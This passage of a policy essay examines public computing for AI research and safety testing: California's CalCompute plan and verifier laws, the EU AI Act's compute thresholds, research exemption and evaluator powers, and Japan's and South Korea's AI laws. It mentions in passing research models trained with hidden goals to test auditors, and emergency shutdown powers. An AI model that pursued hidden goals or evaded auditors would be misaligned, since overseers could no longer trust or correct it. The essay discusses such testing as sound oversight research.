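SB 53 provides only for a plan for CalCompute. It sets up a consortium within the Government Operations Agency, which includes the state's technology department, to develop "a framework for the creation of a public cloud computing cluster". The agency must send the consortium's report to the legislature by January 1, 2027. The framework has to promote AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable", at a minimum by supporting research that benefits the public and widening access to computing. The state would have to own and host the platform and employ staff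 to run it and help its users. The consortium should try to place CalCompute within the University of California, which could then accept private donations for it.

The law gives the consortium 14 unpaid members. The head of the agency appoints eight: four from universities and national laboratories, and four technical experts. The Speaker of the Assembly appoints three from labour organisations, and the Senate Rules Committee appoints three from groups such as consumer advocates and ethicists. Their report must cover California's existing cloud infrastructure, CalCompute's cost and possible funding sources, how to govern it, who may use it, the technology workforce and any deals with companies. The consortium dissolves once it has delivered the report.

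The Assembly committee described CalCompute's purpose as supporting "AI research and safety testing". The enacted section on CalCompute doesn't mention testing or reserve computing time for safety research.

### A law without an appropriation

The last clause of that section makes it operative "only upon an appropriation", and SB 53 provided no money. The state left CalCompute out of its May 2026 budget review, according to StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources* (2026). The UC CalCompute Coalition, an independent group that supports the project, had been nominating candidates for the consortium and asking for the appropriation. The coalition explained on its website that nobody could form the official consortium until the legislature provided the money.

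An independent group already working with the agency then formed a consortium itself. Its director, Daniel Romo, told StateScoop that the agency "gave us their blessing". The members include researchers from seven California universities, among them Stanford HAI and the University of Southern California, and outside organisations such as New York's Empire AI initiative.

The independent consortium is a different body from the one in SB 53. The agency's approval can't replace appointments by the Speaker and the Senate, so labour and consumer groups have no guaranteed seats. Its report will have only as much authority as legislators choose to give it. The State of California's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, an entry in the official register of reports that agencies owe the legislature, still lists the framework as due on January 1, 2027. But without an appropriation, the section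 that requires the report is not in force. The consortium intends to meet the date anyway.

It is unclear how well funded this work is. CalCompute, a non-profit with the same name as the planned cluster, has appealed for donations on the crowdfunding site Manifund to support research for the framework report. The UC CalCompute Coalition's *Coalition Research* is organised around the seven topics that SB 53 lists, including cost, and describes the work as in progress. The coalition also argues that a publicly owned cluster would not be run for profit and would serve people whom current prices exclude. Because supporters of the cluster are preparing estimates of its cost, legislators would be wise to have someone else check the figures before voting.

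The consortium's main task at present is to map which state agencies, institutions, municipalities and communities have computing capacity, who still needs it, and how they could share it. It is also recording which public benefit programmes use existing resources and which workforce training programmes could gain from better access to AI. Romo wants to turn this inventory into a mapping system that organisations can keep using after January.

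An inventory costs little and may uncover spare capacity. In the federal pilot, researchers asked for far more than they received while a fifth of the partners' resources sat unused. California's supply is also changing, so the inventory would need updating. KQED's *Why California's Universities Are Setting Up Their Own AI Data Centers* reports that the University of California and the community colleges are both discussing larger AI systems of their own while continuing to work with commercial providers.

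A list of machines will be useful for safety research only if it includes technical details, such as how the chips are connected. The 25 A100s that hold a trillion-parameter model need fast connections between them, so single chips in 25 different departments can't do the same job, although they might be enough for 25 smaller projects.

### SB 813 and certified verifiers

In 2026 California also began to build a system of outside checks on AI models. Newsom signed SB 813 and a related bill, AB 1405, on September 9, as Xinhua reported the next day. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), issued on September 18, confirms both signings.

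SB 813 creates a system for certifying independent verification organisations, which are third-party auditors with enough technical expertise to review AI models for safety risks and recommend ways to reduce them. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) gives January 2028 as the deadline for the state to certify these organisations. Before then, the Government Operations Agency must decide who qualifies, and Newsom's order gives it until May 1, 2027 to publish the application requirements and criteria.

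AB 1405 covers audits of whether a company's internal controls and systems comply with state law. The agency must open a register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may carry out these audits.

OpenAI supported both bills and urged Congress to adopt mandatory national safety requirements. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them, arguing that California was creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing, which could leave companies with conflicting rules. That concern is reasonable when it comes to the details of an audit, but waiting for agreed standards could leave the state without qualified verifiers for years.

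SB 813 provides for verifiers but does not appear to require any developer to hire one. Newsom's order asked the agency to consider whether large developers should have to host verifiers on site, and his office later presented mandatory oversight as a new proposal. The law also does not specify how verifiers will get compute. They could need a lot. According to The Next Web, one recent investigation of OpenAI's agents used about $400,000 of API credits, which OpenAI supplied free. If the agency requires applicants to have their own computing capacity, it will favour large firms. If it doesn't, some certified verifiers may rely on compute from the companies they check.

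### The November 2026 report

Newsom's order also required the agency to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws by November 16, in consultation with national experts. The recommendations had to cover four subjects: on-site verifiers, independent checks of companies' safety documents, a "kill switch" for frontier models, and a broader definition of the incidents that companies must report. Although compute was not among them, the agency included CalCompute in its report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*.

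The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) sets out the main recommendations. The state would write baseline safety standards, and companies would have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The state could also order an immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

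The report recommends that CalCompute be publicly owned and operated, according to StateScoop. Independent researchers could use it to test advanced AI systems, evaluate safety measures and look for security risks. The money would come from a surcharge on the fees that AI developers pay to independent verification organisations.

This would clearly connect CalCompute to the rest of the safety law, which SB 53 did not do. It would also avoid a weakness of NAIRR, where companies decide what to donate and can pause their contributions. A developer would owe the surcharge by law and have no say in which projects it funded.

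It is unclear who would pay the verifiers. The Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026) quotes Bullock, who criticised the federal draft, calling the California report "excellent". Bullock also pointed out that the report leaves the legislature to decide who selects and pays the verifiers. Having the state do both would avoid the conflicts of interest that Bullock sees in the Illinois law. But if the state paid the verifiers from general funds, developers would pay no fees and the surcharge would raise nothing, so the legislature would need to charge developers directly.

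Governor-elect Xavier Becerra will have to take up these proposals. He promised to start work with the legislature in January 2027 on standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown authority. His statement doesn't mention CalCompute, so the state could again postpone the cluster while it acts on the other measures.

### What a surcharge could buy

Suppose that developers pay verifiers $50 million a year and the state adds a surcharge of 10%. Both numbers are only for illustration. The surcharge raises $5 million, and at a price of $2 per GPU-hour this pays for

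$5,000,000 ÷ $2 = 2,500,000 GPU-hours,

which is enough to run 2,500,000 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 285 chips day and night for a year.

The result depends heavily on the price. Two dollars is slightly more than Amazon's five-year price for an A100 in 2024, about $1.86 per hour. Newer chips or shorter contracts can cost more. The last column of the table shows how many awards the same money would cover if each were 50,000 GPU-hours, the size of the model application to NAIRR.

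| Price per GPU-hour | GPU-hours for $5 million | Chips running all year | Awards of 50,000 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 2,500,000 | 285 | 50 |
| $3 | 1,667,000 | 190 | 33 |
| $4 | 1,250,000 | 143 | 25 |

These are rental prices, whereas SB 53 calls for a state-owned platform. At the 2024 price of about $30,000 per H100, $5 million would buy 167 chips. The state could use them for several years, so four years of purchases would give it at most 667 chips, about as many as the University of Texas at Austin bought in 2024. The real number would be lower, because the surcharge would also have to cover buildings, electricity and staff.

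Like NAIRR, a cluster of 285 chips would be tiny compared with a company's fleet but still useful for studying open models. If the chips had as much memory as the larger A100, they could hold 11 copies of a trillion-parameter model, enough for several teams to work at the same time. For closed models, the state could use the same $5 million to fund 12 investigations, each with $400,000 of API credits. A strict requirement to spend the surcharge on state-owned hardware would therefore rule out some of the most useful tests.

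Fifty million dollars in fees may also be optimistic, because SB 53's duties fall mainly on a few large developers. If there were ten, each would have to pay verifiers $5 million a year. The state also has until January 2028 to certify the first verifiers, so the surcharge would probably raise little before then.

Charging a percentage of audit fees would make verification more expensive, so a developer that can choose how much testing to buy may buy less. CalCompute would also lose income if verifiers found cheaper ways to do the same work. A charge based on a developer's revenue or training compute would avoid both problems, and SB 53 already uses those two measures to decide which companies it covers.

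State tax rules could also limit what the surcharge pays for. Under Proposition 26, which California's voters passed in 2010, most new state charges count as taxes and need a two-thirds vote in both houses. The exceptions include charges that cover the reasonable cost of regulation, such as inspections and audits. A surcharge that paid for testing regulated developers' models might qualify for that exception, but one that paid for crop research or community projects would be much less likely to.

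### Whether a safety law is the right place

Someone could favor both public compute and safety rules but want them in separate laws, and California's experience gives this view some support. CalCompute failed with SB 1047 because of a dispute over other parts of the bill, and its planning deadline slipped by a year. Including it in SB 53 did not secure money for it in the 2026 budget, and the developers' duties took effect without CalCompute. A line in the budget could have produced some computing capacity by now.

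In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53 as a system in which companies are trusted to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. They conclude that California needs a stronger system of evaluation and assessment. If a law depends on verification, it makes sense for the same law to provide for the people and computers that do the checking.

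That is a good argument for connecting the developers' duties to a supply of testing capacity, but the capacity doesn't have to come from a state-owned cluster. California could rent chips, buy API credits or require developers to run outsiders' tests on their own machines. A public cluster is most valuable when a tester needs to keep work private from the developer, for example to analyse records of a model's behaviour without revealing which ones look suspicious.

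The objection is persuasive against SB 53 as enacted, because the law's two parts hardly depend on each other. It is much weaker against the November proposal, in which the safety law would provide both the funding and a reason to give verifiers access. A separate computing law would have to create its own source of funding.

The closer connection would make CalCompute more vulnerable to challenges against the safety law, such as the federal draft's override of state AI laws. Running a cluster probably doesn't count as regulating AI development, so CalCompute itself might survive the override. But if the override ended mandatory verification in California, much of the fee income behind the surcharge could disappear.

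Romo disagrees about how much of CalCompute should be for safety. He supports the report's recommendations, especially those on transparency and independent testing, but told StateScoop that safety oversight is "such a small aspect of what we're talking about". He sees a larger need for communities to have some sense of control over the companies that build AI. The consortium is also looking at how public computing could help universities, non-profits and community groups that can't afford commercial services. State agencies face a similar problem. In June 2026 Newsom announced a contract that gives them Anthropic's Claude at half price, and an agency that comes to rely on it will have less bargaining power when the contract ends.

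The text of SB 53 is closer to Romo's view than to the agency's report. Its two minimum aims for CalCompute are research that benefits the public and wider access to computing. The cluster could meet both without ever testing a frontier model.

However, a surcharge of this size couldn't pay for what Romo wants. If each researcher received four GPUs, the typical number in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey, 285 chips would serve 71 people. The chips would make little difference to anyone if they were spread across all of California's universities, non-profits and local governments. CalCompute could also stop prioritizing safety over more popular uses, as NAIRR did after the first call.

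California could reserve all or most of the computing that the surcharge pays for for independent testing. It could meet the wider need from the general budget, donations to the University of California and any spare capacity found in the inventory. Many community projects would need little computing because they would run only small models. SB 53 calls for recommendations on which users and projects CalCompute should support, so the consortium's January report is the natural place to propose this split.

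## The EU AI Act: threshold, research exemption and evaluators

The EU AI Act uses compute to decide which AI models face the strictest rules. It has no counterpart to CalCompute, and the EU supplies computing power through a separate supercomputer programme. The Act has no special category for universities or public bodies. Like companies, they have duties that depend on why they train a model, whether they release it and how much compute they use. The Act still affects the three sectors differently, because companies train large models to sell and universities mostly don't.

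### Two compute thresholds

The Act's rules for large models apply to "general-purpose AI models", which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. Anyone who puts such a model on the EU market must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Under *Article 51*, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to be in this group. The European Commission can also add models below this threshold that it considers equally capable or influential.

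The Act gives no compute figure for the wider group of general-purpose AI models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) suggest a threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models that generate text or speech, or that generate images or video from text. This is only a rough test. For example, a chess program trained with ten times as much compute would still fall outside the rules. The guidelines don't bind developers or courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

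The Commission had first proposed a threshold of 10^22 FLOP, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). A footnote in the final guidelines explains the change. Academic groups or research non-profits had trained several of the draft's example models purely for research, using less than 10^23 FLOP, and the Commission decided that such models were not typical of what the Act should cover. It therefore set the threshold with academic research in mind, although the footnote does not mention the compute divide.

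To see how far universities are from these thresholds, suppose that a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second during training. This is about 40% of an H100's top speed in 16-bit arithmetic. The upper threshold then takes

10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 3,600) ≈ 6.9 million GPU-hours,

or 58 days on 5,000 chips. At $2 per GPU-hour, the run costs about $14 million. The 600 H100s that the University of Texas at Austin bought in 2024 would need 16 months. Reaching 10^26 FLOP takes ten times as long, so the 5,000 chips would run for 19 months and the 600 for 13 years.

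Reaching the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP takes 69,000 GPU-hours. A 50,000-hour award, the size of the model application to NAIRR, provides 7.2 × 10^22 FLOP on these chips. A somewhat larger award could be enough to train a model that the guidelines treat as general-purpose.

One academic project has already come close to the upper threshold. In September 2025 two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, an open language model with 70 billion parameters. They trained it on about 15 trillion tokens. A common estimate is six operations per parameter for each token, which gives

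6 × 70 × 10^9 × 15 × 10^12 = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP,

nearly two-thirds of the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

### What the research exemption covers

The Act contains two exclusions for research, and the amendments of July 2026 left both in place. Under *Article 2*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, an unofficial site that tracks the law, the Act does not apply to models "specifically developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research". It also does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. The recital that explains these exclusions, on the same site, gives respect for the freedom of science as a reason.

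A university could therefore train a model with 10^25 FLOP, use it only for experiments and have no obligations under the Act. If it trained several versions with hidden goals to test whether auditors can find them, it would not have to assess the risks or notify the Commission. This helps safety research, which sometimes requires models that nobody would want to release.

A capable research model could do as much damage if stolen as a commercial one, but only the commercial developer has to meet the Act's security requirements. The exemption matters little while few universities can train models near the frontier. If governments supply much more public compute, they should attach security conditions to the largest grants, because the Act doesn't require research models to be secured.

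Companies benefit from the exclusion for work before release, but its limits are unclear. In its guidelines, the Commission treats a model's lifecycle as starting with the main pre-training run. It expects developers to estimate the model's compute before that run and to notify it within two weeks of learning that the model will exceed 10^25 FLOP. These expectations are hard to reconcile with an exclusion for all development before a model reaches the market. A developer could argue that it has no obligations until then, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

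A model used only inside an organisation can still fall under the Act. Under the guidelines, a model also counts as placed on the market if internal processes that rely on it are essential to a service for others or affect the rights of people in the EU. A ministry that trained a model and used it to decide benefit claims would probably meet that test. If the ministry commissioned a university to build the model but released the model itself, the ministry would be the provider. In a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator, which in European research projects is often a university. Systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes are exempt, regardless of who runs them.

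### When a university releases a model

A university that puts its model on the EU market becomes a provider like any other. The Act's definition of a provider includes public authorities and other bodies, and covers models supplied free of charge. The supply must be "in the course of a commercial activity", which leaves some doubt about whether a university that gives away one model is covered. Under the Commission's general guide to EU product law, it matters how regularly someone supplies products and with what intention. But the AI guidelines list uploading a model to a public repository as an example of placing it on the market, and they contain no general exception for universities.

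The university's duties then depend largely on the licence it chooses. If anyone may use, change and share the model freely, the university doesn't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, and a university outside the EU doesn't have to appoint a representative there. The university still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

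A university that releases a model under a research-only licence loses the Act's open-source exemptions, because the guidelines do not accept such a licence as open-source. But the restriction also supports the claim that research is the model's sole purpose, in which case the Act doesn't apply. The licence could therefore leave the university with no duties, or with more than an unrestricted release would. A licence that is free for academics but charges companies is worse for claiming both the open-source and research exemptions, because the guidelines treat it as a way of making money from the model.

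The open-source exemptions do not apply above 10^25 FLOP. If the makers of Apertus released a successor trained with twice as much compute, they would have to notify the Commission and take on the duties for systemic risk. They could argue that the model is an exception and poses no such risk. The Act links systemic risk to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and under the guidelines this standard rises over time. An academic model trained with 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP would probably be far behind the best commercial models in late 2026, so the argument should be strong.

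The university would have to prove this, though. Under the guidelines, providers should submit evidence such as benchmark results and are advised to add details of the model and its training. The duties continue while the Commission decides. A provider that breaks the rules faces a fine of up to 3% of its yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine for a university would therefore be at least €15 million, which is about the cost of the computing for the whole training run.

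Most safety research on other people's models carries no such risk. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A team retraining an open model that took 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train could therefore use up to 10^24 FLOP, or about 690,000 GPU-hours, without exceeding that threshold. That is nearly 14 awards of 50,000 GPU-hours, far more than light retraining requires.

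### An ageing threshold

Legislators set the threshold at 10^25 FLOP in 2023, when few models came near it. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. Article 51 requires the Commission to change the figure when technical progress makes this necessary. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) listed a review among the Commission's priorities for the year. The official text of July 2026 still had the original figure.

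Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who has warned of catastrophic risks, also supported a revision. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would put it out of reach of nearly every university, even one with a large public grant.

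One reason to be careful about raising the threshold is that better training methods let developers get more capable models from the same compute. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2026 can do more than one trained with that amount in 2023, so it may be more dangerous even if it is less remarkable for its time. If the Commission raised the threshold, its power to add smaller models one at a time would help, provided it had the staff and evidence to find the dangerous ones. Making the presumption easier to rebut would solve most of the problem for universities without releasing companies from their duties.

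### Triggers in California, New York and Anthropic's proposal

SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations is ten times higher, but its duties start earlier. A person becomes a "frontier developer" by starting a training run of that size, whether or not they release the model. The text published by the California Legislature has no exemption for universities or for research. A university that trained such a model would have to report critical safety incidents even if the model never left the laboratory. If the university released the model to the public, it would also have to publish basic information about the model. Giving the model to outside evaluators wouldn't count as a release.

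Many large American universities would meet SB 53's revenue test, which counts revenue from any source, because they collect more than $500 million a year from tuition, research grants and hospitals. One that used a public grant to train a model with more than 10^26 operations could therefore have the same duties as OpenAI. A small college with the same grant would have only the basic duties and would not face the law's civil penalties, which apply only to large developers. SB 53 does not define "person", so a state university might argue that the law doesn't cover it.

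California will have a chance to fix this. The state's technology department must review the definitions by January 1, 2027 and every year after. It must consider input from academics and whether outsiders can verify who the law covers. Counting only revenue from AI would be a simple correction.

The version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 explicitly exempted accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they were doing academic research. The bill mainly covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. It valued compute at market prices for cloud services, so a free grant of compute would probably have counted towards that sum. At $2 per GPU-hour, 10^26 operations cost $139 million. Without the exemption, a university that used public compute to train a model above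 the operations threshold would probably have exceeded the cost threshold too.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after she and the legislature agreed changes that brought it closer to SB 53, including a revenue threshold of $500 million. A university planning a run of this size should rely on the amended wording rather than the June text. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, notes that SB 53 and the RAISE Act place duties only on developers. SB 1047 had also covered companies that supply compute. Under the newer laws, a public cluster such as CalCompute would not have to check what its users train.

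In June 2026 Anthropic proposed federal rules with a lower compute threshold and a tighter financial test. Quartz reported that the rules would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by companies that earn over $500 million in AI-related revenue or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. These companies would have to test their models and hire at least one independent evaluator, and the government could block a dangerous release.

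A university could not realistically meet either financial test. At $2 per GPU-hour, $1 billion buys 500 million GPU-hours, enough for 72 training runs of 10^25 FLOP. A very large university consortium might meet the spending test if a regulator combined its members' budgets and treated it as a company. The proposal identifies commercial developers well, but it would leave a government or university model outside the rules however capable it was.

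| Rule | University trains just above 10^25 FLOP | University trains just above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No duties if only for research; systemic-risk duties if placed on the market, unless rebutted | Same |
| California's SB 53 | Not covered | Covered from the start of training; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue |
| New York's RAISE bill, June 2025 text | Not covered | Exempt for academic research |
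| Anthropic's proposal | Not covered | Not covered |

The EU's approach of applying duties at release suits academic work best, because that is when a model starts to affect other people. California's approach is better at catching dangers inside a laboratory. A law could combine the two by requiring only light duties for research models, such as notice and secure storage, and applying the full set at release.

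### The Commission's power to evaluate models

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has been able to test them itself since August 2, 2026, the date given by artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*. It may do so when a provider's documents are not enough to establish whether the provider follows the law, and it may also investigate systemic risks at EU level. The official text, the European Commission's *Article 92*, lets the Commission appoint independent experts and request access through an API or by other means, including source code. Providers that refuse face fines.

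*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) greatly strengthens this power. The European Commission may ask for a model's weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change its state while it runs. It may demand as much access as the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators are doing.

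One sentence in the regulation comes close to a rule on sharing compute. The Commission may set minimum requirements for performance, latency and throughput, which means how well and how quickly the model responds and how many requests it can handle. Suppose evaluators need 100,000 runs of an agent and each run occupies one chip for an hour. To finish within a week, the provider would have to set aside

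100,000 ÷ 168 ≈ 595 chips.

The provider may not impose technical or other limits that seriously obstruct the evaluation, so an ordinary customer's quota would probably not satisfy such a request.

The rules on access do not state who pays for those chips. The natural reading is that the provider does, since it must supply the access, but a company could dispute a very large bill. The Commission also needs its own computing if it takes a copy of the weights to test elsewhere. So far it has mostly planned to buy expertise. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety, covering risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Most of that money has to pay for people, but if all of it went on API credits, it would cover roughly two dozen investigations like the $400,000 one at OpenAI.

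### The scientific panel

On June 1, 2026, the European Commission appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts for two years (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). The panel advises on which models pose systemic risk and how to evaluate them. A majority of its members can issue a "qualified alert" about a dangerous model, which gives the AI Office grounds to evaluate it. A third of the members can support a request for information from a provider.

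The panel needs evidence for an alert but has few means of producing it. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) lets members prepare alerts on their own initiative but provides payment only for tasks that the AI Office has requested. Its section on remuneration covers fees, travel and subsistence but does not mention computing. A professor on the panel who suspects a problem would have to investigate it with the university's chips or with credits obtained elsewhere. The Next Web pointed out in September that the panel's powers do not specify who pays for the compute.

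The independence rules make this harder. Members of the panel may not have a contract with an AI provider that could affect their independence. Before appointing someone to evaluate a model, the Commission must also consider any resources they share with a provider and any contracts they have had with one during at least the previous 12 months. Neither automatically excludes anyone. But many academics can study large models only with credits or cloud time that companies donate, so the researchers with the most practical experience may look the least independent unless they have public compute.

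### Compute budgets in the Code of Practice

The Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, but CSIS notes that it doesn't require evaluations by third parties.

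## Shared computing in the AI policies of Japan, South Korea and India

The main AI laws of Japan and South Korea cover the supply of computing as well as the conduct of AI companies. Japan's law places a loose duty on the state, while South Korea's mostly permits the government to help. India has no general AI law, but it funds a scheme from the government budget that helps researchers and small companies pay for chip time from private providers. None of the three countries gives researchers a legal right to computing time.

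### Japan's duty to share facilities

Japan's AI Promotion Act became law on June 4, 2025. Article 12 directs the national government to take "necessary measures" to expand large-scale computing facilities and promote their shared use, according to the government's translation (Japanese Law Translation, *Act on Promotion of Research and Development*, 2025). The article also covers data sets. The government is supposed to make the facilities and data sets widely available to research institutes, including universities, and to businesses that use AI. Under Article 10, it should also take the legislative or financial measures this requires.

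An outside group that tests AI models could probably qualify as a research institute if it also studied the technology. The intended users in Article 12 do not include ministries or local authorities. The Act treats them mainly as bodies that provide support and adopt AI, although a regulator might also need chips to examine a model.

Article 12 seems hard to enforce. The Act contains no penalties and sets no number of chips, deadline or procedure for requesting computing time. A professor who asked for time on a public machine and didn't get it would struggle to prove a breach, because the government decides which measures are necessary. The government is instead held accountable politically. Under Articles 18 to 24, a headquarters made up of the whole cabinet and chaired by the prime minister drafts a national AI plan, which the prime minister must publish once the cabinet has approved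 it.

The Act also places few demands on companies. Article 7 directs businesses that use AI to cooperate with government measures, and *AI Regulation in Japan*, from the legal publisher Chambers, describes their obligations as limited. The Act sets no compute threshold and does not require companies to share their computers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* calls the approach to enforcement cooperative.

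The Act addresses safety in other articles. Article 13 calls for guidelines in line with international norms, and Article 16 has the government study cases in which AI harmed people's rights and then advise those involved. That work could require computing, but the Act doesn't reserve any shared facilities for it. Article 6 might help critical researchers, because it obliges the government to respect researchers' independence when its AI measures involve universities. A scientist could cite it against a ministry that tried to steer public computing away from awkward subjects.

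The Act sets no target for computing, so delivery cannot be measured against it. Japan had large public research computers, such as Fugaku, well before 2025, so a new cluster would not by itself show that Article 12 had worked. A better test would be whether spending on shared AI computing has grown faster since the Act, and whether computing time reaches universities that previously had little.

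### Support for smaller users in South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, also translated as the AI Framework Act, took effect on January 22, 2026. Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, separates its promotional provisions (mainly Articles 13 to 26) from its regulatory ones (mainly Articles 27 to 36).

Article 25 covers AI data centres. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act*, the government "may" give administrative and financial support for building and running them, and the centres are meant to serve businesses of all sizes. The word "may" means the government isn't required to provide this support. Article 17 goes further for small and medium-sized companies, which must receive priority in support programmes. This gives a small company an advantage over a large one when both apply, but it doesn't guarantee chips to either.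 The list of articles published by the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) also includes Article 17-2, on support for the cost of using AI products and services.

*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, objects to the priority for small companies. It argues that expensive research and global expansion require large firms, so the law should support companies of every size according to their strengths. Dividing the chips among hundreds of small users would not produce a Korean model that can compete with the best American ones, so the objection is reasonable if that is the goal. But it is weak if the goal is to widen access, because a large firm can borrow money or sign a long rental contract, and a subsidy is less likely to change what it can do. Universities get little from either position, because both concern companies.

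### Safety duties in the same law

Article 32 imposes safety duties on developers whose AI systems exceed a threshold of training compute. They must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry. The government's decree sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's figure. Park explains that the duties apply only if the system also uses state-of-the-art technology and poses a risk of broad and significant effects on life, safety or basic rights.

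The same ministry oversees both parts of the law, but they have little else in common. Article 32 does not give outside testers computing time or require companies that receive public support to accept stricter testing. Park found that in early 2026 no Korean model had reached the threshold and only a few American models probably had. Korean companies could therefore benefit from the support while the safety duties fell on foreign ones.

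The government could use either of two articles in the law to justify reserving public chips for safety testing. Article 12 establishes an AI Safety Institute under the science ministry to analyse risks and develop ways of evaluating models, and Article 30 covers support for verifying and certifying the safety of AI. ITIF considers compute a poor predictor of risk. It wants to drop the compute threshold and have the institute test models after release, in the sectors where failures matter most. Under that approach, the institute would need a reliable supply of computing and access to models, because it could rely less on developers' reports.

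The penalties give companies little reason to worry about Article 32. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. At $2 per GPU-hour, the computing for a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs nearly 7,000 times as much. The ministry can also order a company to correct or suspend its activities, which could do the company much more harm than the fine. However, the ministry has announced a one-year grace period for investigations and fines, with exceptions for serious matters such as deaths or human rights abuses. Article 32 has therefore not been seriously tested in 2026.

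### South Korea's 50,000 chips

South Korea's targets for chips are much more definite in its spending plans than in its law. The table combines an April 2025 plan by several ministries, *‘국가 AI역량 강화방안’ 후속조치* (2025), with the country's official AI action plan, the National AI Strategy Committee's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026).

| Source of chips | GPUs | Target date | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented from private owners | 2,600 | Immediately, in 2025 | 172.3 billion won |
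| First supply for a national AI computing centre | 10,000 | End of 2025 | 1.46 trillion won |
| Sixth national supercomputer | 8,500 | First half of 2026 | Not listed |
| Total that the government should secure | At least 50,000 | End of 2028 | Not listed |

The South Korean government had aimed for 50,000 GPUs by 2030, and the committee recommended moving the target to 2028. That would be about 14 times as many GPUs as NAIRR's machines had in January 2026, although South Korea has less than a sixth of the population of the United States. If each chip were as powerful as an H100, the total would still be about 3% of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

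Researchers will get only some of these chips. The action plan asks the science ministry to prepare for training and running large models with them, including a government project to build a frontier model. It also requires state-led data centres to be open to regional companies, start-ups and researchers, and calls for a policy to secure GPUs for scientific research and share them between institutes. Small manufacturers, public health centres and certain hospitals are to receive vouchers. *South Korea Trends and Developments* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes plans for more than 15,000 GPUs by 2028 that research institutions, start-ups and smaller companies could use at subsidised prices.

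The recommendation on the 50,000 chips sets no share for universities or safety research. The committee gave the ministry until the end of 2026 to decide how to allocate the government's GPUs, and this decision will matter more to universities than the total number of chips. For public bodies, the plan also asks the intelligence service to set up a system by mid-2027 for testing the safety and privacy of AI, with help from private security companies and ethical hackers. This system would be an obvious candidate for some of the public chips.

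A fleet of this size could also bring the two parts of the Basic Act together by accident. If each chip did 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, 50,000 of them would reach the compute threshold in

10^26 ÷ (50,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 5,000,000 seconds,

or 58 days. The government could thus supply the chips for the first Korean model to exceed it. Park reads the ministry's guidance as placing the safety duties on those who develop and provide AI, so a company that released such a model could be covered, while a university that kept one for its own experiments probably would not.

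The ministries aimed to make the rented chips, the first 10,000 and the supercomputer available by mid-2026. The national centre was not due to open until around 2027. In February 2026 the committee still considered the planned supply inadequate for a country that wants to be among the world's top three in AI.

Parliament has since passed a special law to speed up the construction of AI data centres. The law combined six bills from the ruling and opposition parties, according to the law firm Shin & Kim. Asia Business Daily's *Government to Prepare Subordinate Statutes for AI Data Center Special Act* reports that the government promulgated it on June 9, 2026. The law will put permits through a single office and exempt some centres, such as smaller ones outside the capital region, from an assessment of their effect on the power grid. It takes effect in March 2027, according to Digital Today's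 *AI strategy committee begins preparations to implement AIDC special act*. Faster permits should increase the number of chips in the country, but they don't help a university that can't afford to rent those chips.

### India's subsidised chip time

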